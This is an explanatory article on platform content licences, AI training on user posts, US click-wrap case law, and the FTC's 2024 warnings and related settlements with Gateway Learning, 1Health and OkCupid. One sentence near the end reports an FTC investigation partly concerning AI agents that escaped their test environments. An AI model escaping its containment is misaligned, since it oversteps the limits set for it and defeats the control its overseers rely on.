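# Terms of Service, User Content and AI Training: Platform Licences, the FTC's Warnings and the Value of a Click

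## How platforms obtain rights over what users post

Social networks, forums, photo hosts and online marketplaces publish material that their users make. In most countries, a person who writes a post or takes a photograph owns the copyright in it from that moment, and so controls its copying, adaptation and public display. A platform has to copy a post to store it and show it to anyone, so it needs the owner's permission. The terms of service, the contract that users accept when they open an account, include a clause called the content licence that grants this permission. Under the licence, users keep ownership of what they post and allow the platform to use it.

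Platforms wrote these clauses broadly long before anyone wanted posts for artificial intelligence. Companies now train AI models on very large collections of text, images and video, and the big platforms hold a great deal of this material. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it predicts the material well. Some platforms train their own models, while others sell access to companies that do. In both cases, platforms usually cite their terms as the source of their right, and many have rewritten those terms to mention training. In 2024 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, warned that making such a change quietly may break the law. The rights a user has granted depend first on the wording of the licence.

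### One licence, phrase by phrase

X (Twitter until 2023) is a useful example because its licence names AI training and its corporate affiliates include SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. The wording used here has been in force since 9 October 2026 and appears in ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training*, part of an archive that tracks platforms' terms. According to the archive, those terms were still in place on 17 November.

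A user grants X the licence by choosing to "submit, input, create, generate, post, or display" content. The November 2024 terms, reproduced in X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), a filing under a California disclosure law, listed only submitting, posting and displaying. "Input" and "generate" suit a chatbot better than a timeline, because a person inputs a prompt and the system generates an answer. A neighbouring clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces from the January 2026 version, makes users responsible for their content and counts "inputs, prompts, outputs" as part of it. Under the two clauses together, a question typed into an AI feature on X falls under the licence, even if the user never publishes anything.

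In *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), its summary of the January 2026 changes, X told users that they were responsible for prompts and outputs. In *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), its summary of the October changes, X added responsibility for features that act autonomously on a user's behalf. Neither summary mentions that users also license their prompts to X.

X's licence is "worldwide", so it has no territorial limit. It is also "non-exclusive", which means that the user can license the same work to others. A photographer who posts a picture on X may still sell it to a newspaper, but she can't honestly promise the newspaper that nobody else has rights in it. "Royalty-free" means that X owes nothing for the use, and under a later sentence in the clause, access to the service counts as "sufficient compensation".

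X also has "the right to sublicense", or pass its permission on to third parties, and the clause explicitly allows it to make content available to other companies, organisations or individuals. This part of the licence has the most obvious commercial value, as Reddit's sales of access to its users' posts show. X also controls bulk access to the posts, although it doesn't own them and its licence is non-exclusive. Its terms of November 2024 forbade anyone else to scrape the site (collect its pages by automated means) without written consent, and set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that a violator views in a day.

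X's licence includes the rights to "use, copy, reproduce, process", "adapt, modify" and "distribute" what users post. Many platforms' licences add the right to make "derivative works", the American copyright term for new works based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. X's licence omits the phrase, though "adapt", "modify" and the listed examples of "transforming" and "translating" cover many of the same uses. The drafters knew the term, because the November 2024 text uses it in a paragraph restricting what other people may do with content on X.

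By October 2026 the licence also covered "anything referenced therein", meaning things a post refers to. It is hard to tell what this adds, because nobody can license what belongs to someone else. The 2024 terms handled other people's material more conventionally, by making users promise that they hold the rights needed to grant the licence.

X's licence is broad, covering media and distribution methods "now known or later developed" and use "for any purpose". As an example of how X may improve its services, the terms then list using content for "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", generative or not.

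The clause has no end date, and it does not provide that the licence ends when a user deletes a post or closes an account. The November 2024 terms also listed the section that contains the licence among those that continue after termination. Deletion may well remove a post from view, but nothing in the clause obliges X to stop using a copy it already holds. Deleting a post also does not change a finished model that was trained on it.

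### The clause without the AI words

X's 2026 clause would permit training even without its reference to machine learning. To train a model, engineers copy posts into a dataset, convert them into numbers and run them through the model many times. "Copy", "reproduce" and "process" describe that work well enough, and "for any purpose" allows it whatever the reason. The AI wording follows "including, for example", so on a plain reading it illustrates a permission that X already has.

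It is less clear whether the older wording covers AI training. Diffchecker's *X Terms of Service Difference Sept 2023 and Nov 2024* shows that the 2023 licence had most of the same verbs and the same right to sublicense, but lacked "for any purpose" and did not mention AI. Its stated uses were to "provide, promote, and improve the Services" and to syndicate posts to other media. X could argue that a model trained on posts improves the service. A user could answer that a chatbot sold by subscription is a new product, and that "later developed" does not cover training because the phrase refers only to media and distribution methods. Much would depend on the model, since one that ranks the timeline improves X much more clearly than a general-purpose chatbot does.

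X's November 2024 terms provided that changes "will not be retroactive", which supports an argument that the 2023 wording still governs whatever people posted before 15 November 2024. But the same sentence gave the most current version control over X's whole relationship with the user, so it could also be argued that the newer terms cover those older posts.

### Why training appears in two documents

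Terms of service are a contract in which each side takes on obligations that a court can enforce. A privacy policy describes what personal information a company collects and what it does with it, and usually requires nothing of the reader. Its legal force comes mostly from laws that require such a notice and, in the United States, from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices and so applies to a company that departs from its policy.

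Training belongs in both the content licence and the privacy policy because a post is a work that somebody owns and also information about a person. Much of what a platform holds is only information about people. Fortune (2023) reported that X already collected location data, payment information and records of how people interact with advertisements. Nobody holds copyright in having looked at an advertisement, so data of that kind falls under the privacy policy rather than the content licence. In the version of the policy that Fortune reported in August 2023, X reserved the right to train its models on "the information we collect and publicly available information", more than a year before its licence mentioned AI.

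X's terms of November 2024 made the privacy policy part of the user agreement and treated use of the service as consent to the policy. ConductAtlas' *Third-Party AI Training Data Sharing (Opt-Out)* reproduces a passage of the policy under which outside recipients may train their own models on a user's information unless the user opts out. The licence in the user agreement has no opt-out, and opting out under the policy does not narrow it.

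### How American courts decide whether a user agreed

The licence binds users only if they accepted it. Hardly anyone reads terms of service, but under American contract law, users can accept them without reading them if they have notice of the terms and do something that shows assent.

In the leading cases, companies were trying to enforce an arbitration clause, which keeps a dispute out of court, or a clause that sends it to a court of the company's choosing. Those cases did not concern content licences, but a user accepts the terms as a whole, so a screen that presents them too faintly to bind a user to arbitration will seldom bind that user to a content licence.

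Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's review of recent rulings, places online agreements on a spectrum. Click-wrap, at one end, requires the user to accept by a deliberate act such as ticking a box or clicking "I agree", and courts often enforce it. Browse-wrap, at the other end, puts the terms behind a link somewhere on the site and states that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Courts enforce it much less readily. Most sign-up pages fall in between. They use what lawyers call a sign-in wrap, a line such as "By signing up you agree to our Terms" near a button that serves another purpose.

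For the middle and lower end of this spectrum, the test is inquiry notice. The company must show that its notice was clear enough for a reasonable person to know that terms applied, but it need not prove that the user read or knew them.

The test goes back to *Specht v. Netscape* (2002). People had downloaded a free program, SmartDownload, by clicking a button on Netscape's website. They later sued, alleging that the program sent Netscape information about their browsing, and Netscape replied that they had accepted an arbitration clause. The only mention of licence terms was below the download button, where visitors would see it only if they scrolled down. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, refused to enforce the clause. It reasoned that a careful person who wanted the program had no reason to scroll, and that clicking "Download" does not show agreement to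 terms that the visible part of the page doesn't mention.

In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the same court reached the opposite result. Uber's registration screen was uncluttered, and a line directly beneath the button told users that creating an account meant agreeing to the linked terms. The court found this sufficient, although users could register without opening the link. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and the rest of the West Coast, held that the notice must be reasonably conspicuous and the user must do something that unambiguously shows assent. A click unambiguously shows assent only if the page explains that clicking means agreeing.

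The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) applied that rule strictly. ClassPass sells subscriptions to gyms and fitness classes. A customer had gone through a landing page and three further screens to buy one, and ClassPass argued that she had agreed to arbitrate by using the site. Hunton's *It’s a Wrap* gives the wording on the three screens. The first tied agreement to clicking "Continue" or "Sign up with Facebook"; the next had "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy"; the checkout page had "I agree to the Terms of Use". By two votes to one, the court found no contract. The notice on the first screen was not conspicuous enough, and the customer had done nothing on the other two that unambiguously showed assent. According to Fenwick's *That’s a Wrap*, the majority was troubled by small grey type, a position outside the path a person follows when signing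 up, and wording that did not match the label on the button.

Outcomes since then have depended on small differences in design. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit declined to hold a subscriber to terms that a video service had linked in small grey text below two large red buttons. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), the Sixth Circuit enforced terms on a mortgage-referral site where the notice was directly under the button and the link was blue, though it called the question close. The Ninth Circuit, ruling against the home-security company SimpliSafe in August 2026, considered the nature of the transaction as well as the pages' visual design, because people who open a lasting account expect terms more than people who make a single purchase.

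Grok's sign-up page failed this test twice in 2026. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* covers *Skaggs v. X.ai*, decided in California in August. The plaintiff had used Grok repeatedly for questions about his finances and health, and he alleged that it disclosed private information. The judge thought such a user should have expected terms, but she still found the notice too easy to miss. It was light grey with a white link on a black page, and it came after the line "Already have an account? Sign in", where a new user would stop reading. In October a second California judge reached the same result in *Rose v. SpaceXAI*. If these users never accepted Grok's terms, the company cannot rely on any content licence in those terms and would need another ground for using what they typed.

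X's own terms fared better in *Chen v. X Corp.* (October 2026), where a New York court held a user to the November 2024 version partly because he had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up announcing it. That version added AI training to the licence, but the dispute concerned only where Chen could sue. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman doubts the ruling, pointing out that nothing in the pop-up told users that "Got it" meant "I agree", and that Chen had no lawyer to argue this. In an earlier comment on *Chabolla*, Goldman called the whole "-wrap" taxonomy "trash". His criticism is fair, since courts usually decide these cases by what the user saw on screen rather than by the label.

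Whether a platform can change its terms for people who joined long ago is a harder question. KQED reports on a suit against xAI in which one plaintiff opened his Twitter account in March 2009, when, according to his lawyers, the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions. Photobucket's treatment of former users raises the same question.

### Agreement, scope, deception and data protection

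Arguments about training on user content tend to run four questions together, and a company can win on one and lose on the next.

Whether a user agreed to a platform's terms depends on contract law and screen design, and the answer can differ between two people using the same app. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania case of May 2026, two customers of a financial app had to arbitrate because they had clicked "I agree" on a clear screen in 2025. A third customer's claims stayed in court because she had seen only a vague 2019 screen with a "Continue" button.

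If the user did agree, the next dispute is over what the licence covers: whether "improve the Services" includes building a chatbot, whether a right to sublicense includes selling an archive to an AI company, and whether new wording applies to old posts. X's 2024 rewrite of its terms went a long way towards settling the first question for later posts.

Deception is a separate question, which in the United States the FTC mainly handles under Section 5. The agency asks whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them. A company can have a valid contract and still have misled the person who clicked to accept it, for instance by promising one thing in its privacy policy and doing another.

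Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and a clause in its terms does not automatically provide one. X's November 2024 terms for European users contained the same words about training AI models as its American terms. Those words may license the copyright in a post, but they do not settle whether X may process the personal information in it. When Meta began training on Europeans' public posts, it relied on its own "legitimate interest" as the legal ground and did not ask for consent.

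## The FTC's 2024 warnings and the cases behind them

The FTC has no rule on training AI models with what users post. Its position comes from Section 5 and from two blog posts that its staff published five weeks apart in early 2024. The posts rely on two settlements, from 2004 and 2023, each involving a company that had loosened its privacy policy and applied the change to existing customers.

### The two posts

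The January post came out on the 9th, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FTC Warns AI Companies to Honor Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* (2024). FTC staff addressed it to "model-as-a-service" companies, which build AI models and sell access to them. In the staff's example, online stores, hotels and banks pay such a company to use its language model in their customer-service chatbots. Those customers may enter internal documents or pass on their users' data, and the AI company has a reason to train on it because it always wants more data.

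Some of these companies promise not to train on user data. FTC staff warned that a company may be liable if it breaks such a promise, whether it trains on the data directly or "through workarounds". The promise counts wherever the company made it, whether in an advertisement, its terms of service or elsewhere. Omissions can also mislead people. Staff cited a photo app developer that told users it would not run facial recognition on their pictures unless they switched the feature on, but did not say that this was true only in some places.

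The broadest statement in the January post is that a company risks breaking the law if it keeps or uses consumers' data for new purposes without clear and conspicuous notice and affirmative express consent, meaning a clear act of agreement to the specific use. In the FTC staff's view, surreptitiously changing the terms does not meet that standard, nor does a disclosure behind a hyperlink, in legalese or in fine print. Staff also reminded companies that the FTC had made some businesses destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy known as model deletion.

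On 13 February staff followed with the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), which deals with companies that already hold a lot of their users' data. These companies want to use the data for AI products but have promised to protect it, and staff expected some to resolve the conflict by quietly rewriting the promise. The post's central warning is that it "may be unfair or deceptive" to adopt more permissive data practices, such as sharing data with third parties or using it for AI training, and to tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms of service or privacy policy.

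That warning covers only companies that adopt a more permissive practice and tell consumers about it solely through an amendment that is hard to notice and applies to data the company already holds. Because staff named terms of service as well as privacy policies, a rewritten content licence can fall within the warning.

Further down, the staff write more firmly that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege" on them. The central warning might allow a platform to make a retroactive change if it emails every user, since nothing about the change is surreptitious, but the later passage would not, because an announced change is still unilateral. The January post, which calls for affirmative express consent, favours the stricter reading. Lawyers drew a more cautious lesson at the time. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing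 privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) concluded that simply updating the posted policy may not be enough notice.

### The Section 5 tests, applied to a photo site

Suppose a photo site opened in 2018 with this promise in its privacy policy: "We will never share your photos with anyone you haven't chosen." In 2025 the company replaces that sentence with one allowing it to use photos "to develop AI", without notifying anyone. It then trains an image generator on everything users have uploaded since 2018.

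In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out the test for deception, based on principles it had drawn from decided cases. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, but the Commission does not have to show that it actually misled anyone. Here the representation is the company's promise, and whether the company broke it depends on how the training happened. If the company gave the photos to an outside AI firm, it plainly shared them. If it trained the model in-house, it will argue that the photos never left its servers.

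The next element is a problem for that answer, because the Commission judges the practice from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. When a statement has two meanings to reasonable people and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Many reasonable people would take "never share" to mean that their pictures stay among friends, which is hard to reconcile with a public generator that might reproduce parts of them. The consumer's reading must still be reasonable. In the 1983 letter's example, a few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who makes it in America has not deceived them.

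Pointing to the edited policy would not help the company much, because under the 1983 letter fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading statement, and users who read the promise in 2018 had no reason to check the policy again.

Finally, the point must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not otherwise make them. In deception cases, it treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because people who would have chosen differently without the deception have been injured by it.

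A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. According to an FTC speech, the agency used its unfairness power in the 1970s against whatever it saw as violations of "public policy", which alarmed Congress. The agency narrowed the test in 1980, and Congress wrote the narrower version into the statute in 1994. Under the 1980 FTC statement, the injury must be substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

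The photo site's users could hardly have avoided this injury. They uploaded their photos years before the change, nobody told them about it, and deleting a photo now does not change a model already trained on it. If the company had written to them a month ahead and given them a simple way to remove their photos, it would be much harder to show that the injury was not reasonably avoidable.

The company would cite the benefits of a useful new product and of competition with larger image generators. The Commission weighs such benefits, along with the costs of any remedy. But the company could have had most of those benefits by asking users first or by training only on new uploads, so it is fairer to count only what it gained by using the old photos without asking.

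The difficulty is showing injury. The 1980 statement mainly covers financial loss and risks to health and safety. It excludes trivial or speculative harm and, ordinarily, emotional harm. A professional photographer who loses commissions to the generator has a concrete loss, and someone whose face appears in its pictures might too. Most users would only be annoyed. The FTC's best answer is a footnote accepting that a small harm to many people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. It is debatable whether either applies to the typical user of a photo site.

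### Gateway Learning: rules changed after the game

The older of the two precedents shows how the agency divides a case between these tests. Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics", a reading programme for children, and used its website to collect parents' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, and each child's age and gender. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company promised in its privacy policy not to "sell, rent or loan" personal information without explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. It also promised to notify people of material changes to its practices, on the site or by email, and let them opt out.

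In April 2003 Gateway began renting marketers its customers' details, including their children's gender and age range, without asking for consent. On 20 June it posted a new policy under which it might give names, addresses and phone numbers to "reputable companies", and it did nothing else to alert customers. It continued renting out details, including those of people who had signed up under the old promise, until it suspended the practice on or about 1 July.

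The FTC brought three charges:

- Gateway's promises not to rent customers' information without consent, and not to provide information about children, were false. This was deception.
- Gateway applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. This was unfairness.
- Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes and did not. This was deception.

The charges suggest when each test applies. Deception covers the weeks when Gateway was renting data while its policy still promised not to. The new policy allowed Gateway to rent names, addresses and phone numbers, so the FTC relied on unfairness to challenge the renting of details collected under the old one. The unfairness charge therefore rests on about eleven days of renting. Gateway was still breaking its word about children, because the new policy repeated the promise to give no one information about them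 and Gateway kept renting it. The alleged injury, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), was unwanted mail and telemarketing calls, which are a small harm spread over many people.

Under the settlement, Gateway could not disclose anything it had collected before 20 June 2003 without customers' opt-in consent. It also had to get opt-in consent before applying any future material change to data it already held, which is stricter than the opt-out it had originally offered. The FTC called the case the first of its kind, and Howard Beales, its consumer-protection director, said in the announcement, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned. All five commissioners voted for the order, which was to last twenty years.

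Visa was concerned that the order's opt-in requirement could be read as a general rule. It asked the FTC to confirm that the requirement did not apply under the federal financial-privacy rules, which let banks rely on opt-outs. The FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret or alter those rules, and that the opt-in requirement was a remedy "appropriate under these circumstances".

### 1Health: a violation before any sharing

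1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, sold DNA test kits. Customers posted a saliva sample, filled in a health questionnaire, and received reports on their ancestry and their risk of conditions such as obesity and blood clots. Only one of the five counts in the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, concerns changing the terms. The other four accuse the company of making false statements about its security, about storing DNA results without names, about deleting data on request and about destroying saliva samples. The company had left health reports on at least 2,383 people in a publicly accessible online folder and ignored two warnings before a security researcher sent a third.

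The fifth count is the one relevant to AI training. From at least 2017 until April 2020, 1Health's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information only for narrow purposes, such as having a laboratory process a sample, or with the customer's consent. In April and December 2020 it posted new versions that let it share with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers, and with other companies for their own marketing unless a customer opted out. The new versions applied to everyone, including people who had bought a single kit years earlier and had no reason to visit the site again, and 1Health did not write to any of them.

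The FTC charged 1Health even though the company had reserved the right in its old policy to change it at any time, to give notice by posting the new version, and to treat any later use of its services as agreement. The FTC set out this clause in its complaint. Many platforms have similar clauses.

The FTC charged 1Health with unfairness, although the complaint acknowledges that the company had not yet shared anything under the new wording. The FTC reasoned that 1Health could start at any time without further notice, and that exposure of genetic data can lead to discrimination and to economic or reputational harm. It cited the company's advertising, which centred on padlocks and privacy, as evidence that customers cared about controlling their data. On this theory, a platform that quietly rewrote its terms to allow training on old posts could break the law before it trained anything.

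The 1Health settlement is weak support for applying the same reasoning to AI training on ordinary user content. Genetic data is among the most sensitive personal information, and the likely harm from leaking it is much easier to describe than the harm from training a model on old holiday photos or forum posts. The 1980 statement also rules out speculative injury, and a court might consider the injury speculative if the company had never acted on its policy. Because 1Health settled, no court considered the point.

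The settlement became final on 6 September 2023. 1Health paid $75,000, which the FTC intended to use for refunds. The payment covered all five counts, so the amount attributable to the retroactive change alone is unknown. The heavier consequence was the order, which bars the company from disclosing health data to third parties without affirmative express consent, whether it collected the data before or after 2020. The FTC (2023) explained in a letter to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that 1Health may face civil penalties of over $50,000 for each violation of the order.

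The final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc* defines that consent in detail. The company must tell customers, separately from any privacy policy or terms of service, which categories of information it will disclose, to which kinds of recipient and for what purposes, and how they can withdraw consent. Closing a message does not count as consent, and neither does agreeing because the design of the screen steered the customer to do so.

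Under that definition, no click on a set of terms would count as consent, however clear the screen. That includes a click on the "Got it" button that helped bind Chen to X's terms. But the definition binds only 1Health. Contract law requires much less, so a platform can have an enforceable agreement that would not meet the FTC's definition of consent.

### What the warning leaves alone

The February post is about broken commitments, and a platform that asks for a broad licence from the start, on a screen users can see, has made no earlier commitment to break. Someone who joined X in 2025 accepted a licence that already allowed use "for any purpose" and named AI training, so the post gives them no grounds for complaint. Section 5 does not require generous terms, and under the 1983 letter an omission is not always deceptive, even when consumers would benefit from the missing information.

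Users' open acceptance of the terms does not excuse misleading statements elsewhere. If a platform advertises itself as a private place for family photos while its licence lets it sell them for training, the FTC can look at the overall impression. Under the 1983 letter, accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline.

Changes that apply only to future content are also outside the warning. Under its order, Gateway could still rent the details of customers who signed up after 20 June 2003, and the policy it posted that July still required customers to write in to opt out. A platform could likewise announce that it will train on everything posted from next month but not on older posts. Users who dislike this can stop posting, but FTC staff pointed out in February that leaving a digital service is often difficult, which weakens any claim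 that users could reasonably have avoided the change.

The case is harder when a platform adds AI wording to a licence it says was already broad enough. X is an example, because its 2023 terms may or may not have covered training. If they did, the 2024 rewrite did not make its practices more permissive, and X could even present the new wording as greater openness. If they did not, the rewrite did make its practices more permissive, and applying it to old posts looks much more like what Gateway did. FTC staff did not address this. Because the answer depends on the scope of the old licence, a Section 5 case of this kind could be decided on the same words as a contract dispute.

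### How much force the warning has

Neither post is binding. Staff wrote them, and the commissioners did not vote on them. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, notes that even a policy statement from the Commission itself is nonbinding guidance. Users cannot enforce Section 5 in court, so the warning matters only as far as the FTC chooses to act on it.

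The precedents are also weaker than they look, because both are consent orders, which companies sign without admitting wrongdoing and which bind only the company that signed. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, made a related criticism in a letter about a different FTC statement. It wrote that none of the agency's consumer-protection cases involving AI appears to have produced a decision on the merits, so the FTC could not "distill hard law" as it had in 1980 and 1983. This is a fair point about the authority of guidance, but it weakens the February warning less than it first seems. TechFreedom accepts that the agency can explain how established principles apply to AI, and the principle that companies must keep their promises is among the most established under Section 5.

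VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* (2024) also criticised the warning's timing, calling it "late in coming" and pointing to Google's policy update of July 2023. X's new privacy policy, which had its own AI clause, followed that August. Legally, FTC staff announced nothing new. Crowell & Moring's client note *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) made that point in its title, and a company that rewrote its policy in 2023 already had the Gateway case as a warning. But this doesn't do much for users whose posts had already gone into a model, because a later warning can't remove them.

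Since then, the FTC has approached the problem indirectly. It settled with the dating site OkCupid over user photos that went to an AI company and opened an inquiry into Reddit's sales of access to users' posts.

### The posts after the change of administration

Lina Khan chaired the FTC when staff wrote both posts, and her successor, Andrew Ferguson, has removed much of what the agency published under her. In March 2025 the agency deleted more than 300 posts, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Three more disappeared in August and September. They dealt with open-weight AI models (which anyone can download), consumers' complaints about AI, and the risk that AI will harm consumers. In 2026 the FTC's website still carried the February warning on 30 May and the January post on 11 July.

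The FTC did not explain the deletions, so it is hard to tell whether it kept these two posts on purpose. Under Biden, the agency had left older guidance it disagreed with online and added warning labels, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. An unnamed FTC source told Wired that deleting posts outright might breach federal records laws. Section 5 stays the same whether or not a blog post is online, and keeping a post up does not oblige the FTC to bring a case.

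Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Ferguson's dissent from a 2024 settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the agency should not punish a developer for what others might do with its product. By the end of 2025 the FTC had cancelled the Rytr order. A Commission that reads unfairness this strictly would probably still bring the Gateway case, where marketers had used the data, but it might well not bring the fifth count against 1Health, where nobody had. The votes are consistent with this. Gateway's settlement passed 5–0 under a Republican chairman, while the three commissioners who approved 1Health's were all Democrats.

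In its main later statement on AI and Section 5, a proposal open for comment until 31 July 2026, the FTC (2026) argued that an AI company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's answers towards undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal does not concern training data. *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier AI work, which mostly targeted exaggerated claims about what products could do. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version.

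The agency is still interested in AI companies' data practices, however. In September 2026 Ferguson said that its job was to enforce existing laws. Within a week, Zweifel-Keegan writes, reports confirmed a formal FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation is mainly about AI agents that escaped their test environments, but it reportedly also covers how the companies handle consumer data.

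## OkCupid: user photos given to an AI company

In March 2026 the FTC brought its first Section 5 privacy case under Ferguson, according to the law firm Venable's note *FTC OkCupid Settlement*. The case concerned the dating site OkCupid, which had given millions of its users' photos to an AI company in 2014. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out the transfer, and the site had not rewritten its terms to allow it. For years OkCupid denied having shared the photos.

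### The 2014 transfer

Four friends created OkCupid in 2001. Match, whose group also owns Tinder and Hinge, bought it ten years later. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, one founder stayed on as president of Humor Rainbow, the company that runs OkCupid. Another became chief executive of Match Group, LLC, which handled OkCupid's legal work. The founders had also invested their own money in Clarifai, a start-up building image-recognition software.

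In September 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, emailed the OkCupid co-founder Maxwell Krohn to ask for data. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes him as writing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer.

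Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid in return. The two companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the data, which left OkCupid with little control over the photos after sharing them. A simple contract could have limited Clarifai to a particular project and required it to delete the photos afterwards.

Two months later, during an FTC investigation into an unrelated privacy matter, OkCupid stated in a written answer that neither it nor its affiliates had shared users' personal information with third parties, except in aggregated or anonymised form. The FTC closed that investigation in 2015. *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc* (2023), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a later dispute over documents, records the answer.

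### The press report and the fight over documents

The transfer became public on 13 July 2019, when the New York Times reported on companies that collect pictures of faces to train facial-recognition systems. Zeiler told the paper that Clarifai had built a face database with OkCupid images, and that it had access to them because some of the site's founders were investors in the company.

An OkCupid spokeswoman replied that Clarifai had approached the site in 2014 about a collaboration and that OkCupid "did not enter into any commercial agreement". This may have been true, since there was no contract, but she did not say whether Clarifai had the photos. OkCupid flatly told users who wrote in that any implication that it had released their information to Clarifai was "false".

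By the end of that month, Match had finished its own investigation and sent Clarifai a letter demanding that it destroy any profile images it had copied and any "derivative works" made from them. That phrase could arguably include trained models.

In March 2020 the FTC sent Match a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and answers similar to a subpoena. Match handed over about 600 pages by the end of May but withheld many other documents as confidential legal material. Its final list of withheld documents had 271 entries. In a court petition reported by the National Law Review (2022), the FTC accused Match of holding back "nearly every responsive internal communication".

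The FTC filed that petition in May 2022 and sought 136 of the documents. Match asked the court to keep most of the record secret, including its own requests for secrecy, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2023. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2024) shows that in March 2024 the judge recommended making Match produce 42 of the 64 documents still in dispute. Match objected to that as well. The FTC filed its complaint and the settlement on 30 March 2026, almost seven years after the newspaper report.

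### The promise and the practice

In 2014, OkCupid's privacy policy promised not to share personal information "except as indicated in this Privacy Policy", or after telling users and letting them opt out. The FTC compared each kind of sharing the policy permitted with the facts it alleged.

| Sharing that the policy allowed | What the FTC alleged about Clarifai |
|---|---|
| With service providers | Clarifai provided no services to OkCupid |
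| With business partners | The companies had no business relationship |
| Within OkCupid's family of businesses, such as Match | Clarifai was an unrelated company in which the founders had personally invested |
| To meet a legal obligation, such as a subpoena | Clarifai asked for the data by email |
| After telling users and letting them opt out | OkCupid told nobody and offered no opt-out |

The FTC brought a single charge, deception, which requires only a false promise on a point that matters to users. In an unfairness case, the agency would have had to weigh the harm to users against the benefits of better facial recognition. *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls this a traditional theory and says the case's only distinctive fact is that the recipient was an AI company.

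Match argued during the investigation that users knew their profiles were public and that others could collect them. This is a weak answer to a deception charge, because the policy was about what OkCupid itself would share. Accepting that strangers will look at your profile is also different from agreeing that the site can give it to a company along with millions of others. The argument would have mattered more in an unfairness case, where the FTC has to show substantial injury. Match and OkCupid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on the argument.

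### What the case means for rewritten terms

The OkCupid case resembles the FTC's first charge against Gateway Learning, which rented out customers' details while its policy still promised not to. It does not resemble the second charge, which concerned a new policy applied to old data, so it adds nothing directly to the FTC staff's 2024 warning about quiet, retroactive changes. If OkCupid had edited its policy in August 2014 to allow sharing with AI companies and then sent Clarifai photos that users had uploaded years before, the FTC would have needed the unfairness theory it used against Gateway and 1Health.

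The case does show that a privacy policy can restrict AI training without mentioning AI. OkCupid's policy never named facial recognition or machine learning, but its list of permitted recipients excluded anyone not on it. The case also suggests that a broad content licence would not have protected OkCupid, because the FTC relied only on the privacy policy. A company with permission to copy a photo can still deceive the photo's owner about who will receive it.

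The FTC held OkCupid only to its own promise to notify users and let them opt out. If the site had emailed its users and given them a real chance to refuse, it would have kept that promise, even if most of them never opened the message. That is a lower standard than the affirmative express consent that FTC staff called for in January 2024. The charge would also have been much harder to bring if OkCupid had trained a model itself, because its promise was about sharing data.

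A rule against broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. ArentFox Schiff advises clients to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are sure the statement is true and will stay true until the next policy update. The advice is sensible, but a company can also follow it by writing a vague policy that allows almost anything, which does little for people who don't want their photos used to train AI.

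### What the order forbids

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and Match Group Americas, an affiliate that provides services to it, may not misrepresent:

- how far they collect, use, disclose, delete or protect personal information, including photos
- their purposes in doing so
- how their privacy controls work, and what choices users have under state privacy laws

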